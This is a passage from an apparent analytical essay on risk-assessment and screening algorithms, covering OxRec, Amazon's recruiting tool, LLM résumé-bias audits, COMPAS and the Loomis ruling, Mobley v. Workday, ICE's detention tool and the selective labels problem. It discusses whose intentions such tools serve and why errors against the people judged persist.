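The use of neighbourhood and income looks less like an accident. Westerik said the service had taken the 2020 warning very seriously, but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat both factors as relevant. Van Bruggen agreed that leaving out such factors could make risk estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. A service that wants the best available prediction may therefore have a reason to keep a question that counts against people from poor areas, and correcting the software would not remove that reason.

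### From warning to suspension

The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the pause needed careful preparation because it affected the daily work of so many officers. Officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, but they now have a colleague review the estimate instead of using the tool.

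The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the service has checked all the software and made the other improvements. The ministry planned to update parliament in autumn 2026. The Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in development" four days after the pause, with a new validation on Dutch data under way.

The service and the inspectorate also disagree about whether OxRec is an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The service argues that it isn't, because OxRec doesn't keep learning after release. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, point out that the Act doesn't require this. They find the inspectorate's view plausible, since an algorithm derived OxRec's weights from past cases. But they also note that people chose the variables and the structure in advance, as in ordinary statistics. If the inspectorate is right, the service must meet most of the Act's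 requirements for high-risk systems by August 2030.

### Amazon's résumé screener

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported the best-known hiring case in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relying on people familiar with the project. In 2014 an Amazon team began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

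By 2015 Amazon's team had realised that its software was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made it neutral towards those terms but could not be sure that it wouldn't sort people by sex in other ways. It also favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

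Amazon's hiring tool could disadvantage women without anyone at the company wanting to hire fewer of them. Software that learns to find résumés like those of past successful applicants will count anything unusual among those résumés against an applicant, whether or not it has to do with writing good code. The tool therefore favored applicants who resembled earlier ones, although the company wanted the best.

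Amazon dropped the project, as an employer that cared about its hires would. But besides favouring men, the software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so it is hard to know whether Amazon would have kept a version that still favoured men but found good engineers. It is also unclear whether any woman missed out on a job because of the software. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

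### Language models that read résumés

An employer can now automate screening without ten years of its own records, by giving a general-purpose language model a job description and résumés and asking for scores or a shortlist. Any bias then comes mainly from how another company trained the model, and the employer may not know about it. Researchers test for this bias by changing a detail that should not matter, usually the name, and keeping the rest of the résumé the same.

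In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied characteristics. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. This could matter a good deal when a job is competitive. If a group has a 10 per cent chance of an interview, a drop of 2 percentage points means a fifth fewer interviews.

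In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between pairs of candidates for 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice with the male and female names swapped, so neither sex had better résumés overall. The models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time. Some employers might want to favour women or men, but none has a reason to prefer an applicant for being listed first.

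A hiring tool can also favour applicants because of the software they used. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models tend to choose résumés they generated over ones people wrote. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

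Telling a model to be fair may not prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers identified the patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them while the models ran, which usually brought the differences below 1 per cent.

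The audits fairly consistently found that these models favoured women, but An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men where Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black candidates. The direction of a racial bias seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so an employer cannot safely assume that one audit's findings apply to its own system. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and the newer ones may behave differently. The experiments are good evidence that unintended bias can occur, but because they used simulated hiring tasks, they give little indication of how many real applicants it has harmed.

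A human recruiter might not catch the problem. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of one race. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

If a hiring tool chooses between two equally good applicants for an irrelevant reason, the employer loses almost nothing, though it may be sued. The applicant who would otherwise have had the job bears the loss. The employer's results suffer only when the bias is strong enough that the tool ranks a weaker applicant above a better one.

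### Employers who distrust their own filters

Some employers think their screening software rejects good workers. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 8,000 workers and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a Harvard Business School and Accenture report on people who want work, or more of it, but whom employers' usual hiring processes overlook. Of the executives, 88 per cent agreed that their companies screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because the candidates did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skilled jobs, the figure was 94 per cent.

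The filters are often simple. Around half of the companies rejected applicants with a gap of more than six months in their employment history, whether the reason was illness, a baby or a prison sentence. Employers also tend to add requirements to job descriptions over time, and a long list can exclude most good applicants even when every requirement seems sensible. Suppose a filter has ten unrelated criteria, and nine out of ten people who could do the job well meet each one. Only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of those people will meet all ten.

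These survey results don't show how many people the filters wrongly reject, since an executive could truthfully agree with the statement after hearing about a single good candidate who was filtered out. The results also don't establish that the filters fail the employer overall. A company with 500 applicants for one post can lose most of the good ones without much harm if it finds one of them quickly, but losing good applicants is a serious problem for a company with unfilled posts. Fuller and colleagues found that companies which made a point of hiring overlooked workers were 36 per cent less likely to report shortages of talent and skills, although those companies may also differ in other ways.

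The same filter can therefore serve an employer when applicants are plentiful and fail it when they are scarce. The rejected applicant with a seven-month gap is equally badly off in both cases.

### Loan examiners with the wrong target

A lender can also lose money by rewarding its staff for the wrong result. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), by Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, studies a British lender that made high-cost loans. The lender cared about its long-run profit from each customer but judged its loan examiners on whether borrowers defaulted in the short run.

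The researchers wanted to know how much profit the lender made on applicants at the borderline between approval and refusal. The lender assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners were more lenient than others. Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 of every 100 immigrant applicants and a lenient one approves 70. Since the two examiners see similar people, the extra ten must be borderline cases. If the lenient examiner's loans earn £2,000 more in total, the lender makes an average of £200 on each borderline immigrant. If the same calculation for applicants born in Britain gives £50, the lender could make more money by approving more immigrants and fewer people born in Britain.

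In the lender's real data, borderline immigrants and older applicants brought in more long-run profit than other borderline applicants. Examiners were therefore holding them to a higher standard than the lender's interests justified. However, Dobbie and colleagues found no evidence of bias on the short-run measure. The examiners seem to have done what the lender rewarded them for, which was short-run results rather than long-run profit.

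The researchers also tested a decision rule that used machine learning to predict long-run profit. It would have raised the lender's profits and removed the bias against immigrants and older people. A rule that predicted short-run default could well have repeated the examiners' mistake, because it would have had the same target.

This is strong evidence that serving a deployer better can reduce discrimination, because the researchers measured the lender's lost profit directly. But the newly approved borrowers would not necessarily have been better off. A high-cost lender's most valuable customers may be people who repay one loan and then take out another. Some of them will find the credit useful and others will be stuck in expensive debt, but a rule based on long-run profit would approve both.

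### Employers that never learn about some applicants

Even a company that chooses the right target can get a poor tool if its records cover only some kinds of applicant. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studies this problem by comparing two kinds of algorithm for choosing which applicants to interview, using recruitment data for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The standard kind picks the people with the highest predicted chance of success. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes picks people unlike those the company has interviewed before.

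Suppose the company has interviewed hundreds of economics graduates from a nearby university. It estimates that the next one has a 20 per cent chance of getting the job, give or take 2 points. It has met very few applicants from a distant college, so its estimate for one of them is 17 per cent, give or take 12 points. A standard algorithm picks the local graduate, who has the higher estimate. An exploring algorithm compares the top of each range, 22 per cent against 29, and picks the other applicant. If that interview goes badly, the estimate falls and the range narrows. If it goes well, the company has found a source of good workers that it would otherwise have missed.

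Li and colleagues estimated that the exploring algorithm would have selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose. It would also have more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. The standard algorithm also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

Both algorithms therefore raised the company's hiring rate, but they affected applicants very differently. A company that looked only at that rate could be satisfied with the standard algorithm. Exploration appeals to an employer that expects to keep hiring and can wait to benefit from what it learns. The company also measured success by whether it hired an applicant after an interview, so if its interviewers were biased, both algorithms would have learned partly from that bias.

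### When a more accurate tool helps the person it judges

Correcting a tool's mistakes helps some people and hurts others. In lending, the effect on an applicant depends largely on where their true chance of repaying falls. For an unsecured loan like the van owner's, the applicant's threshold is below the lender's.

If the borrower's true chance of repaying is above both thresholds but the tool underrates her, correcting the tool gets her the loan and both sides gain. If her chance is below both and the tool overrates her, the correction protects both the lender and her, since the debt would probably hurt her. But if her chance falls between the thresholds, she may get a useful loan only because of the tool's mistake, and a more accurate tool would refuse her. Correcting a pricing mistake would also hurt anyone who benefits from it, such as the Black borrowers whose risk the online lender's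 model underestimated.

Correcting a hiring tool's mistakes often moves a job from the applicant who would have been hired to one the tool wrongly rejected. Applicants benefit as a group if the tool fills jobs that would have stayed empty or makes matches that last longer. It therefore matters whether a filter is rejecting qualified people during a labour shortage or choosing among more qualified people than there are jobs.

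Greater accuracy helps the people being assessed least when the institution using the tool wants something that is bad for them. A bank that looks for borrowers who will incur late fees will do more harm with a more accurate tool. So will a county that ignores the harm detention does to defendants and uses the extra accuracy to detain more people.

OxRec falls between these cases. A correct version should remove the overestimate of risk that the swapped formulas cause for people outside prison, which is in the interest of both those people and the probation service. It would also give higher scores to many drug users and to people with psychosis. Those higher scores may help them if an officer responds by recommending treatment, but may also lead a court to keep them in prison for longer.

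## Whose intention counts when vendor, institution and officials differ?

Whether a tool works as intended depends on whose intention is meant. This hardly mattered for Amazon's résumé screener, because the company built it for its own use. Most tools involve more parties. Dutch officers, for example, used OxRec on suspects whom no court had convicted, although its developers had fitted it to data on prisoners. When the people who design, buy and use a tool want different things, a result that one of them intended can be a failure to another.

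Three American cases show how the intentions of vendors, institutions and officials can differ. They involve a sentencing tool whose inventor wanted to stay out of the courts, hiring software whose vendor denies making any hiring decisions, and an immigration agency that rewrote the tool it was using.

### A corrections tool in the courtroom

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores people's risk of reoffending from one to ten. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* traces it to Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan. They founded the company Northpointe in 1989 and built COMPAS for the corrections industry. The tool uses 137 questions and also assesses nearly two dozen "criminogenic needs", such as drug abuse and unstable housing, that treatment or support might address.

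Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the results to the reports that judges read before sentencing. In February 2013 Judge James Babler sentenced Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, and Babler said in court that the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison, followed by three years of supervision.

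A public defender appealed and called Brennan, who testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. He had wanted to "stay away from the courts" because he aimed to reduce crime, not punish people. He had gradually softened after realising how many decisions courts make, but he still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. Judge Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months, the sentence he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS.

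By Judge Babler's estimate, COMPAS added six months to Zilly's prison term when used in a way its designer had not planned. Babler may have been wrong about the sentence he would have given without it. Even the reduced term was longer than the year the prosecutor had asked for, so COMPAS doesn't account for all of the severity. Still, no one could establish even this much about how OxRec's errors affected Dutch sentences.

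### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The state's highest court considered the practice in another case. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

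The report containing these scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

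Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check the tool's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret, that its scores were based on the behaviour of a group, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, but may consider them when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, provided that the score is not the deciding factor. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that COMPAS was not developed for use at sentencing.

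These rules are hard to apply together. If a defendant faces either probation or prison, a judge who finds that he can't be supervised safely in the community has in effect decided to imprison him. The court relied on the requirement for independent reasons to keep the two questions separate. But a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, whether or not the score was decisive.

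In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight". That may be true, but it can't be tested, and at the sentencing hearing the judge had told Loomis that the risk assessment tools were among the reasons to think him an extremely high risk.

### One score and four aims

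The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also explained why a risk score is poorly suited to sentencing. It cited four commonly accepted purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution, and segregation (keeping a dangerous person away from the public). COMPAS is designed only to identify treatment needs and the risk of reoffending.

A 55-year-old accountant who spent years stealing from elderly clients may well get a lower risk score than an unemployed 19-year-old who stole a bicycle, but hardly anyone would say the 19-year-old deserves the longer sentence. A long sentence for the accountant might also do more to deter others. A judge who let the score set the length of both sentences would ignore retribution and deterrence.

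Even for the other two purposes, a high score can support opposite decisions. Edward Latessa, who developed a risk tool that Ohio uses, told ProPublica that a judge can learn from such a score that a person on probation will need a lot of services to succeed. A probation officer with limited places in a drug programme has a reason to offer that person one, but a judge worried about public safety may see the same score as a reason for prison. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. That score is useful for planning support, but it could do him serious harm at sentencing.

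It is therefore hard to classify what happened to Zilly. COMPAS estimated risk and need, as its designers intended, so "design misalignment" does not fit well. "Deployer conflict" doesn't fit well either, since the judge shortened the sentence after hearing what the tool was for. The harm came from taking a score out of one institution and using it for a different decision in another, which could have happened even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

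The vendor's intention wasn't fixed either. Brennan and Wells sold Northpointe to a Canadian conglomerate in 2011. After the ruling, the business, now called equivant, published a notice, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, to announce that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The developer's intention could mean that of an inventor who had wanted to avoid the courts or that of a company that publicised its product's use in them.

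COMPAS is better known for a dispute about race. ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe rejected the analysis. If one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a score that indicates the same risk for both groups will generally produce unequal error rates. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of equality a tool should have.

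### Who screens applicants when an employer uses Workday?

A judge clearly made the final decision in the Wisconsin cases, but the parties in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, dispute who makes the hiring decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

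The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract the skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters.

The vendor, Workday, decides how the software recognises a skill, the employer writes the job posting and chooses whether to turn a feature on, and recruiters decide how much attention to pay to the results. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the software rates 60 of them "strong" or "good". A busy recruiter reads those 60 applications and stops, which eliminates the other 440 people. Workday could still truthfully say that its software rejected nobody, and the recruiter that she never turned down a candidate whose application she had read.

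Older applicants might receive lower ratings for several reasons. The software might fail to recognise an old name for a skill that is still useful, which would be the vendor's mistake. The employer might have asked for skills that only recent graduates tend to list, perhaps knowing the effect. Or the software might have learned from the past decisions of recruiters who kept passing over older people.

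Mobley makes an allegation of that last kind about another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector. He claims that it detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday has said in court that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI, though it offered no evidence for this at the time. If Mobley is right, even "the employer's intention" is ambiguous. A company might have a sincere policy of hiring without regard to age while its recruiters quietly ignore it. Software that learned from the recruiters would then follow their preferences instead of the company's policy.

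### The vendor as the employers' agent

US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was neither because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent. She reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional function of employers, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program carries out that function.

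Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet program takes no part in that decision, because the employer supplied the criterion and the software only applied it. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, determines on its own which applicants to recommend.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers who buy it knowing. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be, because the only party that intended to discriminate would not have made the hiring decisions.

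Lin's example involves a malicious vendor, but she found no specific facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and she dismissed that part of Mobley's case. Even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not have shown intent. His remaining claims rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The court can therefore avoid the question of intention, but it must still ask whose practice caused the disadvantage.

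### What Workday told the court in November 2026

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday had argued that it does not recommend applicants. Lin pointed to its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to its description of the skills ratings. Marketing can exaggerate, but a vendor that advertises recommendations will struggle to persuade a court that it makes none.

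The approval required only plausible allegations of a common policy, and it only allowed people to be notified of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 Lin let most of the plaintiffs' newer claims under California law proceed, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris. In September the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent much larger groups. According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday uses the same screening logic for all its customers, so the court can decide once for everyone whether that logic has unequal effects.

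Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. In one, Workday opposes the larger groups, and in the other it asks Lin to break up the existing age group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features using different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. Recruiters and hiring managers at each employer then decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports the company's claim that most customers have never used the skills-matching feature.

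| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What Workday says | What the court has ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens applicants? | Employers delegate screening to Workday's software | Employers make every decision | The agency claim is plausible enough to proceed |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes, across many employers | No, they consider only job qualifications | No finding |
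| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Mobley originally claimed that it did | No | Claim dismissed for lack of specific facts, though new evidence could revive it |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Yes, because the software is common to all of them | No, because employers use it differently | Preliminary approval for the age claim only |

A hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone or that the company acted as an employer's agent.

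Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that a rejection by an employer using Workday isn't good evidence that AI was responsible, but the features could still have had an effect, because most applications for most jobs fail anyway. If a tool cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 6 per cent to 4 per cent, they would lose a third of their interviews, yet nearly all of their applications would end in rejection or silence either way. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to compare interview rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the tool.

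The plaintiffs don't seem to have made that comparison for age. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If Workday describes this fairly, it is a serious gap in the plaintiffs' case. It also shows how a division of labour can keep basic facts out of an applicant's reach, because employers hold the hiring decisions, the vendor holds the software, and the applicant has only rejection emails.

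Workday may be describing its customers' freedom accurately without answering the plaintiffs. An employer can control whether a feature is on and still have no idea how it rates people. In that case the employer intends to screen applicants cheaply, the vendor intends to sell a useful feature, and nobody intends the effect on older people. The effect would be a design misalignment from both companies' standpoint. If employers learned about it and kept the feature on because it saved them money, their intention would have changed without any change to the software.

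### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government may deport. Officers then decide whether to keep each person in detention while the case continues. Since 2012 ICE has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend a decision. ICE both set the tool's rules and used its results, so a vendor's intentions are not at issue, but the agency's own intentions changed over time.

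The tool's stated purpose was to estimate whether a person was likely to flee or endanger the public, and to recommend detention or release. An officer made the decision, and a supervisor could overrule it. Noferi and Koulish (2015), in *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment*, trace the tool's design to criminal justice reforms that had reduced pretrial detention. They describe it as the largest experiment in US history with assessing risk before a hearing, since it could affect more than 400,000 people a year.

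In 2015, ICE reportedly stopped the tool from recommending bond, a payment that secures someone's release until their case is decided. In June 2017, it also removed the "release" recommendation. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, however low the person's risk.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the second change to measure how much the tool influenced officers. ICE made the change suddenly, so he could compare decisions shortly before and after it, when the officers and the people they arrested were unlikely to have changed much. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

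Hausman found that after the tool could no longer recommend release, officers followed its recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before. If they had been judging each case for themselves, they might have disagreed with the tool far more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who went against the tool and ordered release. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person now had to depart from the tool's advice and then defend the decision to a supervisor.

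This is good evidence that the edit itself affected people's liberty, though exactly how is less clear. Officers may have trusted the recommendation, found it easier to agree, or taken the change as a sign of what their superiors wanted. An instruction sent to officers at the same time could also explain part of the drop. But about half of the releases continued even though the tool never recommended one, so officers did not always follow it.

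### Misaligned with its first design or aligned with its owner?

The edited tool was badly misaligned with its original purpose. It was supposed to separate people who needed detention from people who didn't, which it could not do without "release" among its possible answers. An engineer who had only the original specification in July 2017 might have reported the missing answer as a bug.

ICE deliberately removed the tool's option to recommend release, so this was not a bug. If its leaders wanted fewer releases, the tool did what they wanted. The people who rewrote the rules were also designers of the tool, so it produced only what its current designers intended. Under the usual distinction, this is an especially clear case of deployer conflict, because the change could only work against people hoping for release.

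Calling ICE's tool misaligned after the 2017 edit assumes that the first design has special authority, which it doesn't earn merely by being older. If ICE had started with a crude rule to detain everyone and later added a release option, few people would object that the improved tool no longer served its original purpose. The objection to the 2017 edit has to be that the first design served a better purpose, or one that the law required.

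Even the tool's first design may not have been as neutral as its name suggested. Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain its algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations, although ICE presented them as estimates of flight risk and danger. Even before the 2017 change, only around 10 per cent of decisions led to release. Some of the people detained may have been high-risk, so that figure alone doesn't prove the tool was too strict, but it gives little reason to think that ICE corrupted a lenient tool.

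The intentions of ICE staff mattered as well as those of the leaders. *The Human Factor*, a study of the officers and supervisors who used the tool, points to the agents' political preferences and argues that context influenced both how they used the algorithm and how the agency edited it. When the tool could recommend release, an officer who favoured detention had to override that recommendation. After the 2017 edit removed it, officers who favoured release had to override the tool instead. The edit therefore expressed the leadership's view and also strengthened the position of staff who favoured detention.

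### An agency's mandate and its leaders' aims

A bank may choose its own goals within the law. It can aim for growth, profit or stability, and change that aim later. Courts and public agencies have less freedom because the law sets their goals and gives them duties to the people they judge. A Wisconsin court must sentence each defendant as an individual and rely on accurate information. Immigration detention is a civil measure, not a punishment, so ICE needs a reason to detain someone, such as a risk that the person will flee or harm others.

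The leaders of an institution are also agents of someone else. The head of a bank answers to its owners, who mostly want the profit it is trying to earn. The head of an agency is supposed to carry out a mandate from the legislature and the constitution, on behalf of a public that may include the people the agency detains. A tool can therefore do exactly what the agency's leaders want while those leaders depart from what the law requires.

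Suppose the law allowed detention only for people with more than a 20 per cent chance of absconding or committing a crime, and that 300 of every 1,000 people arrested fell below that level. A tool that recommended detention for all 1,000 would have an error rate of 30 per cent by the legal standard. If the agency's leaders wanted no releases, its error rate by their standard would be zero.

Evans and Koulish make this kind of argument about the real tool. They say it lost its constitutional basis because ICE tied detention to its enforcement policy instead of each person's risk. They think a lawful version would have to use established signs of flight risk and danger. They also think the agency should check the tool's logic against outcomes, and that immigration judges, advocates and detained people should be able to challenge its results. On this account, the tool served the agency's leadership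 while going against the agency's mandate.

Defenders of the agency can reply that its mandate is in dispute. Immigration law requires ICE to detain some groups of people and gives it discretion over others. Voters elect presidents who promise stricter or looser enforcement, and an agency that uses its discretion as the elected government wishes is not obviously betraying its mandate. A tool that followed its designers' idea of acceptable risk instead of the government's priorities could be less accountable to the public. A court might also reject parts of Evans and Koulish's legal argument.

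The same difficulty arises in sentencing, though the setting is less partisan. The law gives judges four aims with no agreed ranking. A judge who cares most about protecting the public will find a risk score more useful than a judge who cares most about giving people what they deserve, and neither is plainly disobeying the law. Loomis and the court that heard his appeal disagreed about what his right to due process required, so an observer who shared Loomis's view of the mandate would have judged the tool differently than the court did.

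This reply has merit, but some readings of a mandate are still better than others. People disagree about the purposes of punishment, yet the Wisconsin court still ruled that judges must not use COMPAS to set the severity of a sentence. Reasonable people can also disagree about how much risk justifies detention. It is much harder to argue that a system for assessing individual risk may treat the lowest possible risk as no reason to recommend release. An administration that wanted to detain nearly everyone could say so and defend the policy. Putting the policy into software labeled as risk assessment made it harder to challenge, and the tool's methodology wasn't published until eight years after the tool was introduced.

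Hausman's figures are evidence about whether the tool did what ICE's leaders wanted, since releases fell after the recommendation was removed. They cannot settle whether the leaders were entitled to want it, which depends on the law. An officer who released a low-risk person in July 2017 was acting against the tool, and probably against the wishes of the agency's leaders. If Evans and Koulish are right about the law, that officer was also doing the job that Congress and the Constitution had assigned.

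## Why do unintended errors that hurt the people judged go uncorrected?

Nobody at the Dutch probation service wanted OxRec's formulas swapped, but the mistake lasted seven years. An institution's aims may have little effect on whether such an error occurs, but they can affect how long it lasts. Before correcting an error, the deployer has to notice it and decide it is worth fixing. Both are more likely when the deployer bears the loss.

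### Mistakes that leave no record

A lender sees the loss when it approves someone who then defaults, but it has no way of finding out when it has refused someone who would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes a tool learns from (its "labels") exist only for people whom an earlier decision approved or released. Courts have the same problem with pretrial detention. If a released defendant commits a crime, the police may record it, but no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released.

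Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply to a lender, which approves 600 of them.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 |
| Refused | 360 | 40 |

The lender sees only the top row, where 95 per cent of borrowers repay, which looks like a success. It doesn't know that 90 per cent of the people it refused would also have repaid. If it gains $600 on each repaid loan and loses $2,400 on each default, as the van owner's lender did, those refusals lost it $120,000 in profit. Selective labels can therefore hide errors whether or not they cost the deployer money.

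Retraining the tool on newer data may not correct errors against applicants. If the tool wrongly treats seasonal farm workers as bad risks and refuses all of them, next year's data will contain no loans to them, and so no evidence that they would have repaid. The error can then last indefinitely. If the tool had wrongly treated them as good risks, the defaults would have mounted up and the next version would have learned to refuse them, so retraining tends to correct errors in an applicant's favour.

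Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such methods often fail here, even if the data include everything the original decision-makers knew. If loan officers approved one seasonal worker in 20, a modeller can count that worker 20 times, but this is impossible if they approved none. In practice, the data usually also omit some of what the decision-makers knew. A judge may have jailed a defendant partly because of his behaviour in court, so that defendant may differ from a released one with an identical file.

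*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency between decision-makers, as the study of British loan examiners did. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm picks the ten riskiest as the ones it would jail. Researchers then compare the crimes committed by the remaining 80 with those committed by the 80 people the strict judge released. They don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because everyone in both groups was released.

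Contraction can't show whether the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed were dangerous. It also depends on having decision-makers who disagree. If a single tool with a single threshold decides every case, there is no lenient judge to learn from, so full automation can remove the evidence researchers would need to check the tool. Better methods have since appeared, including new ones by Ben-Michael and colleagues, but the difficulty remains. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses these new methods and similarly describes the core problem they address, which is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve on.

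A lender could avoid these problems by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. But if it made the unsecured van loan to 200 people who each had a 0.70 chance of repaying, it would expect to lose $60,000. The lender would bear that loss, and much of the benefit might go to applicants.

### What a repair is worth to the deployer

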